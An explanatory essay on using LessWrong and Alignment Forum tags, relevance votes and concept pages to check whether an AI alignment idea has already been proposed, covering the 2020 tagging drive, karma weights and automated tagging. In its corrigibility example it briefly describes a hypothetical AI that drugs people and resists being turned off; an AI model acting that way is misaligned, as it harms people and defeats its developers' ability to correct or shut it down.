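# Using LessWrong and Alignment Forum tags to check whether an alignment idea is new

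## What are tags and concept pages, and what does a novelty check need from them?

LessWrong is an online forum and group blog that opened in 2009 with a focus on human rationality. It has since become one of the main places where people write about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Much of the early writing on alignment appeared there as posts, so anyone with an alignment idea has reason to search the site before claiming it is new. Users sort posts with tags, such as "Corrigibility" or "Acausal Trade", which connect each post to a page on the topic. These pages are an obvious place to start a novelty check, a search for whether somebody has already proposed an idea. Their usefulness for this depends on what they list, and the LessWrong team built them for several purposes.

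### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller, more selective site that the LessWrong team opened in 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, announced it on its blog. According to that post, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), the designers tied the Forum closely to LessWrong so that established researchers would have room for high-level discussion while newcomers could still take part and prove themselves.

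LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a codebase and a database, according to the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*. Every new post or comment on the Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post appears on the Forum only if a Forum member or an administrator promotes it. About 50 to 100 people could do this in 2021. Others can submit a post to a review queue. LessWrong publishes the post while it awaits review and keeps it up even if reviewers reject it for the Forum.

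The Forum's posts are thus a subset of LessWrong's, so a novelty check that searches only the Forum can miss relevant posts. The AI Alignment Forum team hoped that its site would serve as "the archive and library of the field". A commenter on the same page described a different priority, which was that researchers should be able to trust that everything on the Forum will interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives", meaning posts that belong on the Forum but are missing from it. Most readers will never notice a missing post, but it could be the one that already contains the idea being checked.

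Tag pages also draw on the common database. The AI Alignment Forum's page on corrigibility has the same article as LessWrong's page. The list of posts below the article very probably includes only Forum posts, because the Forum redirects readers who try to open a post that exists only on LessWrong, but the team's FAQ doesn't settle this. Any such filter doesn't apply to the edit history. The Forum's *Wiki/Tagging*, the history page for a tag about the tagging system, includes ordinary LessWrong posts, such as one from 2009 on playing video games in shuffle mode. A checker can avoid the uncertainty about which posts are listed by using LessWrong's version of a tag page, since every Forum post is also on LessWrong.

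### Tags, wiki-tags and the pages around them

"Corrigibility" is a tag, a label that any user can attach to a post, and clicking on it opens the tag's page. A corrigible AI is one that lets its developers correct it or shut it down. As of August 2026, LessWrong's *Corrigibility* page opens with an article that users can edit. The article defines the term, describes some attempts to build a corrigible agent and explains why they fail. Parts of it still read like a draft. For example, the passage on utility indifference, one approach to the problem, starts with the note "explain utility indifference" and then gives only a short account of the method and a difficulty with it. Below the article is a long list of posts with the tag, dated from at least 2012 to the summer of 2026.

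A wikitag is a tag whose page also has an article. LessWrong's *What's a Wikitag?* explains why the two are combined, using the example of functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice. The site could explain the theory on one page and collect the posts about it on another, but a single page can do both.

Some articles are wiki-only pages, which have no list of posts. When an editor changes a page's setting to wiki-only, the site stops suggesting it to people who are tagging and removes the label from any post that already had it. One of LessWrong's examples is "Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI", which resembles a jointly owned essay more than a pointer to a concept. An editor may also make a page wiki-only because its idea is too specific to apply to individual posts. This makes novelty checks harder, because a new proposal is usually specific, and the closest earlier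 statement of it may be in an article that doesn't list later posts.

The Concepts page is the index of tags and concept pages. Since a redesign in February 2025, it has sorted them by the "likes" that users give them. When LessWrong announced the change, one user complained that Rationality Quotes, with 136 tagged posts and no likes, now took many clicks to reach. A team member replied that a large number of posts should not by itself move a page up the list, and that much of the score at that point came from two team members who had gone through the pages themselves. A low place on the list is therefore weak evidence that a tag has few posts. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the same content, is better for a novelty check because it lists LessWrong tags alphabetically with the number of posts beside each.

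LessWrong's *The Core Tags* named six very broad tags as core tags: Rationality, AI Alignment, World Modeling, World Optimization, Practical and Community. Moderators were to decide which of the six applied to each post on the site. "AI Alignment" has since been renamed "AI", so no core tag now covers alignment alone. In August 2026 the LessWrong index listed 20,017 posts under AI, compared with 102 under Activation Engineering, 85 under Acausal Trade and one under Acute Risk Period. It also listed a seventh core tag, Site Meta, for posts about the site itself.

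The number beside each post on a tag page is its karma, the score from other users' votes. Users also have karma, which determines how much their votes count. On the LessWrong corrigibility page, scores range from 212 for a post on instrumental goals down to −2, so a checker can find posts there that voters ignored or disliked. Karma is separate from the relevance score, which is the sum of votes on how well the tag fits the post. The Alignment Forum has its own karma count.

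### What the team built tags for

Tagging began as a way to filter new posts. By mid-March 2020, half of all new posts on LessWrong were about Covid-19, so the team quickly released a system with a single tag to help readers filter them. The general system followed a month later. In LessWrong's *[Site Meta] Feature Update*, Ruben Bloom, a team member who writes as Ruby, described a larger purpose for tagging. He said that the wording was his own and that his colleagues saw the matter slightly differently.

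Bloom started from the site's goal of causing intellectual progress on important problems. He argued that a news site cannot do this because people read its posts in the week they appear and then forget them. Writers need to be able to find valuable posts from earlier years to learn from and build on them. He named tagging as one tool for finding them, alongside search, the wiki and links from a post to later posts that cite it. He had in mind, among others, a researcher who could catch up on a line of work faster by finding the most important posts on a concept.

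Before the system existed, a member of the team had proposed keeping tags separate from a wiki. LessWrong would have a small, controlled set of tags, mainly for filtering current posts on the front page, and the wiki would sort the archive more finely. The model for the tags was lobste.rs, a link-sharing site for programmers with about 100 broad tags. After talking with Bloom, the same team member sketched a page that combined the two functions and called it a "WikiTag".

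In the sketch, the author predicted that many pages would have very incomplete lists, because LessWrong discusses too many concepts to expect anyone to check a post against all of them. Two tiers of tags might help, with a small, stable set that people could learn and hundreds of user-made tags below it. The team ended up with roughly that arrangement, and the user-made tags took on much of the archive work that the first proposal had left to the wiki.

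In July 2020 the team asked its users to help fill the lists. LessWrong's *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* aimed for complete coverage of a ten-year archive, with a good tag for every important concept and the relevant tags on every post. In more relaxed guidance published the same day, the team asked taggers to think of a tag page as a curated list for an interested reader, and said they could skip poor posts and posts that touched on a topic only in passing. This is sensible advice for the researcher in Bloom's example, but it is a problem for a novelty check, because an obscure or badly written post can still be the first to contain the idea.

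### Reading up on a topic and checking whether an idea is new

Someone reading up on corrigibility needs one good introduction and perhaps a few posts to follow it. If a page on corrigibility omits half of what people have written, this reader may lose very little, since a second explanation of the same point adds less than the first. But for someone checking whether an idea is new, a single close match is enough to show that it isn't, and that match could be any post on the subject, including one nobody would recommend.

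Suppose someone thinks of making an AI uncertain about its own goals, so that it will accept correction from the people who know what they wanted. The article on LessWrong's corrigibility page already contains this proposal and an objection to it. In the objection, an AI whose goal is to make humans happy has narrowed the meaning of happiness to two possibilities: the effect of a certain opiate or the effect of a certain stimulant. It starts giving people opiates. When they resist, it concludes that the stimulant must be right and switches drugs. It has learned from their reaction, but it still resists being turned off because it never considered that its programmers might have framed the whole question badly. The checker can stop there, having found both the idea and an objection to answer.

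Other ideas take longer to find. Someone who wants to solve the shutdown problem with incomplete preferences, where an agent has no preference between some outcomes but doesn't regard them as equally good, would have to go down the list to a 2024 post by Elliott Thornley. That post is easy to spot because its title includes both the problem and the solution. The title of "Cake, or death!", a 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong on the same list, gives no clue to its subject. It is on the list because somebody read it and connected it with corrigibility, but a checker who skims for familiar words will still miss it.

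Two measures from the study of search engines make the difference between the reader and the checker exact. Recall is the share of all relevant earlier posts that a search finds. Precision is the share of the posts found that are relevant. Say that ten earlier posts bear on an idea, and that a tag page lists 20 posts, four of which are among the ten. Then

recall = 4/10 = 40%

precision = 4/20 = 20%

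A reader would complain about the precision, since they have to get through five posts on average for each useful one, but four useful posts may be enough for them. Someone checking novelty can tolerate the 16 irrelevant posts, which take an afternoon to get through, but the six missing posts are a problem. If only one of the ten relevant posts contains the full idea, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the page will omit it six times out of ten.

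The checker also cannot calculate recall. Anyone can measure precision by reading the 20 posts and counting the relevant ones, but recall requires the total number of relevant posts on the site, including those no search has found. The example assumes that this total is ten. In a real check nobody knows it, so the checker can't tell whether a page with four relevant posts has missed six others or none.

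Using a broader tag can raise recall, but it greatly lowers precision. If all ten relevant posts carry the AI tag, its page has a recall of 100%, but with 20,017 posts on the list the precision is about 0.05%, and no one will read them all. A specific tag cuts the reading to a manageable amount but misses any relevant posts that users failed to label. Its list can also include posts of little relevance. The corrigibility page, for example, includes a post on steering the language model Llama-2 by altering its internal activations, an announcement of prize winners and an item called "Untitled Draft". Someone checking novelty can tolerate many such posts if the list also includes more of the relevant ones.

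### Timeline

Most of these dates come from LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging*, the tag page that collects posts about the system.

- 21 March 2020: The team announces its first tag, a filter for coronavirus posts.
- 22 April 2020: General tagging opens as an experiment, and only moderators can create tags.
- 9 July 2020: Ordinary users gain the ability to create tags.
- 28 July 2020: The open call asks users to help tag the whole archive.
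- 24 November 2020: The team completes the import of over 500 pages from the old LessWrong wiki, as announced in LessWrong's *Latest & Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates*.
- 28 January 2023: The team makes the front page's tag filters more visible and notes, in LessWrong's *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*, that moderators ensure almost every post has at least one core tag.
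- February 2025: LessWrong imports the public content of Arbital, a discontinued explanatory wiki with many alignment articles, redesigns the Concepts page and lets users create wiki-only pages.

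## How does a post get a tag, and which posts does a reader see first?

A post gets a tag as soon as one user adds it. Anyone with an account can do this, on their own post or someone else's, by clicking "Add Tag" and picking an existing tag. The site counts this as a vote that the tag is relevant. Other users can vote for or against the tag, and the resulting relevance score determines whether the post keeps it and how high the post appears on the tag's page.

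### How the votes add up

The weight of a vote depends on the voter's karma, on the same scale as for votes on posts and comments. *Vote Strength*, by jimrandomh, sets out the full scale. An ordinary vote takes one click and is worth 1 point, or 2 points if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by clicking and holding, is worth 1 point for a newcomer, 3 points at 100 karma, 6 at 1,000 and 9 at 10,000, with a maximum of 16 at 500,000.

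If *w* is the weight of a user's vote and *s* is its direction (+1 or −1), then

relevance score = sum of (*s* × *w*) over all voters

and the post has the tag while this sum is above zero.

Suppose a user with 2,000 karma applies the Corrigibility tag to a post with an ordinary vote, and a newcomer agrees:

2 + 1 = 3

A third user, who has 100 karma, thinks the post is about something else and casts a strong vote against the tag:

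2 + 1 − 3 = 0

A tag needs a positive score, so at zero the post loses the tag and drops off the corrigibility page, although two of the three voters wanted it there. The first user could restore it by switching to a strong vote, which is worth 6 points at 2,000 karma and would bring the total to 4, but would first have to notice that the tag was gone. An obscure post may have only one vote for the tag, so a single objection is enough to remove it.

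Wrong tags can be hard to remove for the same reason. The user who applied a tag can take it off if nobody else has voted on it. Otherwise a user can only vote against it, and that vote may be too weak. In *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread*, where users raised problems with particular tags, a volunteer removing the Fiction tag from chapters of serial stories had to leave it on one chapter because they lacked the voting power. Another user had the same trouble with the tag for logical induction, a formal method for handling uncertainty about mathematical facts. Several posts with that tag were only about this kind of uncertainty in general. The user voted against the tag on those posts, and a team member offered to vote against it too.

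For a novelty check, wrongly removing a tag does more harm than wrongly applying one, but the removed tag may still be on record. LessWrong makes tagging activity public, and in 2020 the team added a page that shows who has applied tags or voted on their relevance. Since February 2025, each tag's history page has also included instances of users applying the tag. Someone who reads that history may find a post that used to be listed under the tag.

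Applying one tag never adds another. Soon after the April 2020 launch, a user went to add the AI Alignment tag to "That Alien Message", which they considered essential reading on AI safety. The post already had the tag for AI boxing, the idea of keeping an AI contained, but it wasn't on the AI Alignment page. In the comments on *Site Meta Feature Update*, the user asked whether the narrower tag should imply the broader one. A team member advised against much formal hierarchy, since most such relationships have exceptions, and suggested giving the post both tags by hand. A broad tag's page may therefore omit posts that have only a related narrower tag, so a checker has to open the narrower tags' pages too.

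### The order of posts on a tag page

A tag page lists the posts with the highest relevance scores first. Raemon and Ravid's *LW Moderation*, the tag page for posts about how LessWrong moderates itself, had these six posts at the top in November 2025:

| Post | Relevance score | Karma |
|---|---|---|
| New moderation tools and moderation guidelines | 6 | 52 |
| Moderation Reference | 6 | 31 |
| What's with all the bans recently? | 5 | 62 |
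| LW Team is adjusting moderation policy | 4 | 305 |
| Thoughts on LessWrong norms, the Art of Discourse, and moderator mandate | 4 | 37 |
| Killing Socrates | 3 | 211 |

"Moderation Reference" is in second place with 31 karma, two places above a post with 305. This order helps readers find posts that few people upvoted, but it reflects the views of very few people. The relevance scores are so close that a single ordinary vote from a user with 1,000 karma would bring the fourth post level with the first two.

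In early 2020, the team's *Quick Guide to Tagging* defined relevance as both how much the tag applies to a post and how good and important an example of the topic the post is. The best explanation of a concept should score high, and a post that uses the concept alongside many others should score lower. Someone checking whether an idea is new often needs a post from the bottom of the list, because the first version of the idea may be a paragraph in a post about something else.

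On a long page, such a post ends up below the "Load More" button. One team member saw this as a benefit, since posts that don't really fit a tag matter less if good ones are at the top and the rest are out of sight. A checker, however, has to load the whole list. Readers can also change the order with a sorting selector (*Featured Tags July 2020*, 2020), but this only helps with posts that have the tag.

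The scoring makes it difficult to mark a post as slightly relevant. One early user applied a tag and then voted against it, meaning to put the post at the bottom of the tag's page. The second vote cancelled the one that had put the post on the page, so the tag disappeared.

### The median-vote alternative

A member of the LessWrong team disliked this system and designed another. The team asked users for feedback on it in 2020, in *Tag Relevance Systems (Feedback Requested)*. Voters would assign each post to one of five levels of relevance, and the site would take the median vote, still giving more weight to users with more karma. The tag page would list posts at the Top level first, then High, Medium and Low, with each level sorted from most to least karma.

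The designer's main argument for named levels was that one person could set up a whole tag page sensibly. Under the additive system, someone who adds ten posts to a new tag can give each only an ordinary or a strong vote. A post that barely touches on the topic gets the same score as a better match until somebody else votes. To move it to the bottom without removing it, the tagger would have to upvote all the others. Votes also go out of date, because people tend to vote on whether a post is too high or too low at that moment. With named levels, a voter can say how relevant the post is.

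The designer expected at least half of all tag pages to have few visitors. A couple of votes would determine the order of posts on those pages, and the designer thought the result would be worse than sorting by karma alone. This would be less of a problem on busy pages because many people would vote on them.

The arguments against were that the proposed system would take about a week to build and that users would have to be taught a second way of voting. Some commenters found the existing system intuitive, and one suggested giving it a year's trial. In August 2020 Multicore, a user who had done a lot of tagging, also objected, in the discussion under LessWrong's call for taggers, that people would vote strategically. If two posts belonged at the Top level but the better one had 50 karma and the other 150, a voter might rate the second one High to get the first above it. Multicore also argued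 that a vote would either change nothing or move a post a long way, and that the voter couldn't easily tell which.

Multicore also worried about vandalism. If a troll with a new account applied a tag to 20 unrelated posts, the additive system would give each a score of 1 and put them at the bottom of a busy page, below good posts with scores of, say, 12. In the median system, the troll's vote would be the only one on each unrelated post, so it would set the median and could put all 20 in the Top level. Any with a lot of karma would then appear above the good posts. Multicore thought the concerns and benefits roughly balanced and had no strong preference between the systems. The team had gone back and forth on whether the change was worth the work.

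For a novelty check, both dangers are smaller than they seem. A page with few voters is often short enough to read to the end, so its order doesn't matter. Vandalism adds irrelevant posts, which take time to read but hide nothing from someone who reads the whole list. The median system would have had one advantage for an obscure post, because a single user could have rated it Low and left it on the page. But it would have made low-karma posts harder to find on long pages. For example, if voters had put all six of the moderation posts mentioned above at the Top level, "Moderation Reference" would have dropped from second place to last.

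### What users should tag

The team asked users for curated lists without weak or barely related posts, and told them to almost never tag event announcements. Users also don't need to add the broad core tags to old posts, because specific tags are more useful there.

The Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, has the same relevance votes, but a user there drew the opposite conclusion from them. *What norms about tagging posts should we have?* advises people to tag liberally and rely on the relevance scores for filtering. A popular post that is only loosely connected to a topic will then rank below a less popular one that is really about it.

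The liberal rule is much better for novelty checks because it includes posts that only mention an idea in passing. These posts will be near the bottom of the list, where a patient reader can still find them, whereas the curated rule leaves them out.

Users judge for themselves how many tags a post needs. In the *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread*, one author asked whether it was acceptable to add many relevant tags to certain posts so that more people would read them. Multicore put one to three tags on most posts and sometimes five or more, and asked of each tag whether somebody exploring it would find the post relevant. Another user pointed out that people often go through the archive with one tag in mind and don't consider the others, so a post with three tags may deserve a fourth that nobody thought of. The team member who replied was happy with four or five tags if they really fitted, but felt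 uneasy about authors adding many tags to their own posts.

### When users should create a tag

If no tag fits, a user can create one. As a rule of thumb, *New Tag Guidelines* (July 2020) recommends that a tag have three high-quality posts, preferably by two or more authors. A tag shouldn't apply to hundreds of posts, so one for every post that explains something in terms of its parts would be too broad. Users should also be careful about creating a tag that overlaps heavily with an existing one. The team reviews new tags and can change or delete them. In 2020 it also kept a new tag off the main index until several posts had it.

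The rule of three makes tags less useful for checking whether an idea is new, though it makes sense for a library. Suppose someone proposed an alignment technique in a single post in 2016 and nobody took it up. Under the rule, that technique shouldn't have a tag. If a technique does have a tag, several people have probably written about it and a checker would have learned of it some other way. A missing tag is also poor evidence that fewer than three posts exist, since the team acknowledged in the same guidelines that many tags are missing only because nobody has created them.

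In a discussion from the 2020 launch, a user asked for an anatomy tag and admitted that it would mostly be for their own posts. A team member cited the rule and doubted that the tag made sense if nobody else wrote about the subject. They suggested that the user create a sequence, an ordered collection of posts, instead. A sequence would help people who already knew the author, but someone searching by topic would find no tag page.

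A topic can also have well over three posts before anyone creates a tag for it. One user in the *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread* had a list of seven posts about satisficers, agents that settle for a good enough outcome instead of seeking the best one. Only one of the seven had the tag for mild optimization, the related idea of an AI that does a task without pushing it to extremes. Anyone who looked for earlier work on satisficers under that tag would have missed the other six. The user considered adding those six to the existing tag, but after reading Arbital's article on mild optimization, they decided that the two ideas were distinct and created a tag for satisficers.

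The three-post rule isn't strict. Another user created a tag for "epistemic spot checks", which are posts that test a sample of a book's claims, when one author had written all of them. The user wanted to write one too and made the tag as an experiment.

### The order of the Concepts page

Someone who doesn't know a tag's name can look for it on the Concepts page. In 2020 this page arranged tags in a hierarchy of topics, although many tags didn't have a place in it yet. LessWrong's February 2025 redesign kept the topic sections and put the pages with the most likes first. A like has the same weight as the user's strong vote, so a like from someone with 25,000 karma counts for 10 points and one from a newcomer counts for 1. Likes are public and don't affect anyone's karma.

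The redesign also introduced lenses, alternative versions of an article that appear as tabs on the same page. Readers like each lens separately, and pages are ranked by the likes on their most-liked version. If the main article on page A has 30 likes and one of its lenses has 50, page A ranks above page B, whose most-liked version has 40. The number of posts under the tag doesn't affect the order.

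The user who complained about the low place of Rationality Quotes wanted to see what kinds of posts there were to browse, and proposed ranking pages by

(*k* + 10) × (*t* + 10)

where *k* is the score from likes and *t* is the number of tagged posts. With no likes and 136 posts, Rationality Quotes would have scored 10 × 146 = 1,460. A page with five posts and a single like worth 9 points would have scored 19 × 15 = 285. With likes alone, the second page comes first. The user conceded that the formula would be hard for readers to understand.

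The team member who replied preferred to leave the order to people's judgement. Users could like a page for any reason, such as its article, its posts or the importance of the concept. Anyone who thought Rationality Quotes deserved a higher place could like it.

The reply is reasonable for a page that shows visitors the site's best material, but a checker who browses from the top sees what a few people with a lot of karma chose to recommend. The proposed formula wouldn't have helped with obscure ideas either, because a tag with three posts and no likes would score 130 and still be near the bottom. The same user noticed that many pages had no category, and the team member confirmed that only administrators could assign one. A new tag may therefore be missing from the section where a checker would look for it. It is better to start by typing several possible names into the site's search bar,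 which also covers tags and wiki pages.

### Which of the 2020 rules still apply

Additive relevance voting very probably still applies in 2026, despite earlier doubts about it. The order of the moderation posts in November 2025 matches their relevance scores exactly, and nothing in the February 2025 redesign replaced relevance voting. The latest scale of vote weights dates from April 2024.

In July 2020, the team let everyone create tags, "at least for now". It has since also let users create wiki-only pages.

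The three-post rule still doesn't prevent tags with fewer posts. The Acute Risk Period tag had only one in August 2026, so a checker shouldn't assume that an idea with a single earlier post has no tag. The biggest change is to the Concepts page, where likes have replaced a system in which users voted on individual edits to an article. The team had hoped the votes would reward good edits, but this didn't work well, and the votes gave readers no way to judge an article as a whole.

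## Which earlier posts lack tags, and what does an empty search show?

An untagged post won't appear on any tag's page, even if it contains exactly the idea a checker is looking for. LessWrong tried to tag its untagged posts in the summer of 2020 and announced that it had reached 100% of its target. But the target covered only part of the archive, and a post could count towards it with a single broad tag.

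### The 2020 tagging drive

Soon after calling for taggers in July 2020, the LessWrong team added a progress bar to the site's front page, showing how many of the 4,735 posts with 25 or more karma had a tag. The bar took about three weeks to fill, and Ruben Bloom announced its completion on 22 August in a post that LessWrong (2020) lists as "Tagging Progress at 100%!". By the end of the month, users had applied 15,440 tags to 8,022 posts, so they had also tagged roughly 3,000 posts below the karma cutoff.

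The cutoff was much harder for old posts to reach than for new ones. In the comments on LessWrong's open call, a team member explained that an upvote on the original site was worth 1 point. By 2020 an ordinary upvote from most longtime users was worth 2, and strong votes brought the average to 3 or 4. The team hadn't recalculated the old votes, so many excellent old posts had much less karma than recent ones. An old post therefore needed 25 upvotes to qualify for the drive, while a recent post needed seven to nine.

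The team member would have preferred a cutoff of about 50 for recent posts, which they thought was roughly equal to 25 for older ones. They considered raising it to 40 and strongly upvoting good old posts to lift them over it. They left it at 25, partly because changing the target late in the drive "felt kinda lame". They had also realised that it was fairly easy to give every remaining post at least one core tag, although more specific tags would still be better.

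This is why "100%" didn't mean that every post had a specific tag. A post proposing a new way to make an AI accept correction counted as finished once somebody had tagged it "AI". The team had wanted more than core tags. Its spreadsheet of the most viewed posts opened on those with no other tags, and the call for taggers described these as the current focus.

Judging by the totals, many posts probably got little more than a broad label. The 8,022 posts had 15,440 tags, an average of 1.9 each. Bloom wrote that most posts above the cutoff had several tags, so many of those below it probably had only one. If all 8,022 posts had a core tag, at most 7,418 of the tags were specific, fewer than one per post.

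One user anticipated this problem during the drive. They skimmed the whole list of tags for every post, which took a long time, because they thought a post with one tag would count as tagged and probably nobody would add the others later. Partway through, the team let users add tags from a menu beside each post in a list, without opening the post, so most of the work could go much faster. A user then advised others to do this only if they had read the post or the tag was very obvious, since a title can be misleading.

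After the bar filled up, another user proposed a second one for posts with at least 30 or perhaps 50 comments, because some old posts had been very active without ever reaching 25 karma. A team member liked the idea and said several posts were worth tagging more for their comments than for the posts themselves. But the team was already considering a different goal, giving every tag a good basic description.

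### How many posts there are

The 4,735 posts in the drive and the 8,022 with tags are both smaller than the 2020 archive, whose full size is unclear. The count for 2026 is also uncertain, but the core tags give a rough range. In August 2026 LessWrong listed these numbers of posts:

| Core tag | Posts |
|---|---|
| AI | 20,017 |
| World Modeling | 8,043 |
| Rationality | 5,966 |
| Practical | 4,742 |
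| World Optimization | 4,072 |
| Community | 2,881 |
| Site Meta | 995 |

The core tags' post counts add up to 46,716, but a post with two core tags counts twice, so the number of posts with at least one core tag is between 20,017 and 46,716. Since moderators try to give almost every post a core tag, the site's total is probably in that range too, unless many old posts still have none. For an exact figure, someone could count the rows in *lesswrong 260509*, a downloadable dataset that stores each post together with its comments.

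Specific alignment tags cover far fewer posts than the AI tag. Aligned AI Proposals, the obvious place to look for an earlier proposal, had 178 posts, less than 1% of the number under AI. Corrigibility had 216. Quantilization, the idea that an AI should choose at random among its better options instead of always taking the best one, had 21. Utility Indifference had three, although the idea is well enough known to have a passage in the corrigibility article.

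Some of these topics may really have so few posts. But it seems unlikely that fewer than one in a hundred posts about AI proposes a way to align it. Many authors probably never added the tag, and no one else did either.

### New tags and old posts

During the 2020 drive, one user asked whether LessWrong needed dedicated taggers. The user expected most of the work to come at the start, after which people could add missing tags as they noticed them. A team member replied that tagging is harder than it looks, partly because "old posts don't reliably get tagged" when someone creates a new tag. The team member added that nearly all working wikis depend on a small group of very committed editors.

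This affects every legacy post, meaning any post older than the tag. *PSA*, a July 2020 post encouraging people to tag, suggested that whoever creates a tag should search LessWrong for the topic and apply the tag to all the relevant results. If everyone did this, a new tag would cover most of the relevant posts from the start. The method wouldn't work for very broad tags because the search would return too many results.

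Searching for older posts to tag also works poorly for specific tags. A search for a term finds only posts that use it, and people often write about an idea before it has a name. Someone who created the corrigibility tag and searched for "corrigibility" would have missed any post older than the word. These posts matter most for a novelty check, but they get the tag only if somebody remembers them or comes across them by chance.

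There may be nobody who remembers the earlier posts on an obscure topic. *PSA* was written by someone who mostly tagged subjects with few posts, such as Hansonian pre-rationality, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson about whether a person's starting beliefs are reasonable given how they came to have them. Few people had read these posts, and most of those readers had forgotten them. The tagger had to know the topic already, so in practice someone interested in it had to decide to make the tag. The Hansonian pre-rationality tag had eight posts in August 2026. An idea would probably have no tag if the only person interested in it had stopped visiting the site in 2013.

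### Sequences, comments and work from other sites

Tags apply to posts, and much of the writing about alignment isn't in LessWrong posts. In 2020, when there were already more than 100 sequences, a user asked for a way to tag them because they were hard to find with a search engine. Users can tag the individual posts in a sequence, but someone who finds one post from a ten-post argument may not recognise the whole idea.

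Work published outside LessWrong was another problem. A user looking at the tag for social status knew of useful posts on two other blogs, Overcoming Bias and Ribbonfarm, but wasn't sure how to add them. One suggestion was to create link posts, which are LessWrong posts that point to another site and can be tagged. The other was to list external work in the tag's article. A second user pointed out that what was probably the main piece on group rationality wasn't on LessWrong.

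Research papers can also be missing from a tag's list. A preprint, a paper released before peer review, appears there only if somebody has made a post about it. A checker should therefore look for outside links in the tag's article as well as going through the posts below it.

Comments are harder to find. Tags apply to whole posts, so a proposal made in a comment has no entry of its own, and the post's tags may be unrelated to it. The same is probably true of most short notes. LessWrong users publish these as comments on a personal page, so notes on many subjects share one title. Someone with a half-formed alignment idea may well publish it as a short note because it doesn't seem to deserve a full post.

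### TagWrong

People suggested automatic tagging almost as soon as the drive began. "Just ask GPT to do the tagging," one commenter wrote under *PSA*. A team member thought GPT would do a decent job but joked about letting an opaque AI organise the concepts of AI alignment. When the team gave GPT-3 a list of existing tags and asked for more, its suggestions included "Robotic Autonomy". Another commenter recommended older, simpler methods of sorting text, and argued that the tagging people had already done wouldn't be wasted because it could serve as training data.

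In January 2023 the team announced that it was using a language model to tag new posts so that the front-page filters would work. A reader who had hidden AI posts would still see a new one for several hours if nobody had tagged it. The model applies the core tags, and its work appears in each tag's history under an account called TagWrong.

Core tags are too broad for a novelty check. The team said it might extend the system to more tags and invited requests, but that the main obstacle was training data. Most tags hadn't been reliably applied to the old posts they fitted. When a post lacked a tag, the team also had no good way to tell whether someone had rejected the tag or nobody had considered it.

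Suppose the team had wanted to train a model to recognise posts about corrigibility. The team would need examples of posts that are about the topic and posts that aren't. It could use tagged posts for the first group and untagged AI posts for the second, but an unknown number of the untagged posts are also about corrigibility. Trained on those as negative examples, the model would repeat the taggers' omissions.

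A person looking at a tag page also can't tell whether users voted a missing post off or never thought about it. In 2020, even the person adding a tag could be misled, because the site gave no sign that a vote had counted if the post's relevance score was negative and the vote didn't raise it above zero. The user who noticed this thought it looked like a bug. The page of recent tagging activity showed that the vote had gone through, but few people knew to look there.

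It isn't clear whether the team has since extended TagWrong to specific tags. A checker can look for the account's name in the tag's history and, if it isn't there, assume that people did all the tagging. The obstacle is probably smaller than in 2023, because newer language models can sort posts from a written definition with few or no examples. Newer models would help with old posts only if the team ran one over the whole archive.

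### Whether tags need to be complete

In the comments on "A Better Web is Coming", a post by the user matto (LessWrong, 2021), Gwern argued with a member of the LessWrong team about incomplete tagging. Gwern is a writer whose large personal website has its own tags. The argument began after another commenter said they sometimes found LessWrong's tags useful.

Gwern had found the tags "useless in every iteration". Users applied them very inconsistently, he wrote, and authors who tagged their posts often used only broad tags such as math, statistics or AI. He thought a tag system had to be reasonably complete, because otherwise a reader might as well go straight to Google. It also had to be refined constantly, and he considered a category with 1,000 members long overdue for splitting. His main example of a system that works was Wikipedia, where any editor can add an article to a category or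 split a category into smaller ones. This takes enormous labour, but people can browse the categories and reasonably expect them to be complete.

The team member replied that LessWrong's tags were for discovering content. They had in mind a user who has read less than a tenth of the site's content on a topic that interests them. The user searches for the topic, opens the tag and finds some good posts at the top. That user mostly needs the best and most relevant posts to have the tag. They said complete tagging would have some benefits but would be "a really big pile of work" even with special tools.

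The commenter who had started the exchange took a position between the two. They agreed that users lacked the energy to apply specific tags, since finding the right ones takes time and earns no reward. For example, matto's post was tagged World Optimization but would have been better with Mechanism Design and Coordination as well. Rarely applied tags also stay rare, because people don't use them and so don't learn that they exist or apply them to other posts. Still, the commenter thought that even poor tags could lead somebody to read up on a subject they would never have thought of, such as blackmail. In their view, tags worked as suggested reading but weren't complete or specific enough for an expert.

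Gwern accepted the point about the circle and added that he would have felt presumptuous editing the tags on matto's post, whereas Wikipedia editors have few qualms about changing categories. He knew only vaguely that users could add tags to other people's posts, and he hadn't known that they could remove them. He thought it unrealistic to expect any one person to fix the problem, given about ten new posts a day and nearly 12 years of older ones.

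He was more hopeful about language models. For his own site, which had about 20,000 external links and documents, he was considering training GPT-3 on his existing categories. It would rank possible tags for every link, and he would accept or reject them by hand. Whenever he added a new tag, he would run the model over everything again, so the tag would reach older material the same day.

The team member's reply holds for someone reading up on a topic, but a novelty check needs the completeness Gwern wanted. Even an incomplete tag page can contain an earlier version of an idea, so Gwern's advice to go straight to Google goes too far. The page is much less useful when the checker finds nothing.

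LessWrong hasn't moved much closer to Gwern's standard since then. By August 2026 at least four tags besides the core ones had passed his limit of 1,000 posts: AI Risk, Interpretability, Language Models and AI Governance.

### Where newcomers' proposals end up

Earlier versions of an alignment idea may often come from newcomers, who write up a proposal before reading much of the existing work. Their posts probably have fewer specific tags. Few people know a newcomer's name, so the post is likely to get less karma, and the 2020 tagging drive prioritised high-karma posts. Readers who would recognise the topic may never open the post. Newcomers can tag their own posts but may not know this or which tags exist. Gwern had only a vague idea of how tagging worked after years on the site, so a first-time author is unlikely to know more.

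Moderators reject some newcomers' proposals before they appear as normal posts. In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon wrote that he had the impression that the team rejects more than half of the new users whose submissions it reviews each morning, and probably more than three quarters, for low-quality text from language models. He was unsure of the numbers because a colleague's count was lower than he expected. LessWrong keeps rejected posts on a public moderation page, so a checker can read them, but few people are likely to go there to add tags.

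Low karma doesn't keep a post off a specific tag's page, however. Users tagged about 3,000 posts below the cutoff during the 2020 drive, and the corrigibility page includes a post with a score of −2. Since 2023, TagWrong has also given new posts their core tags, regardless of who wrote them.

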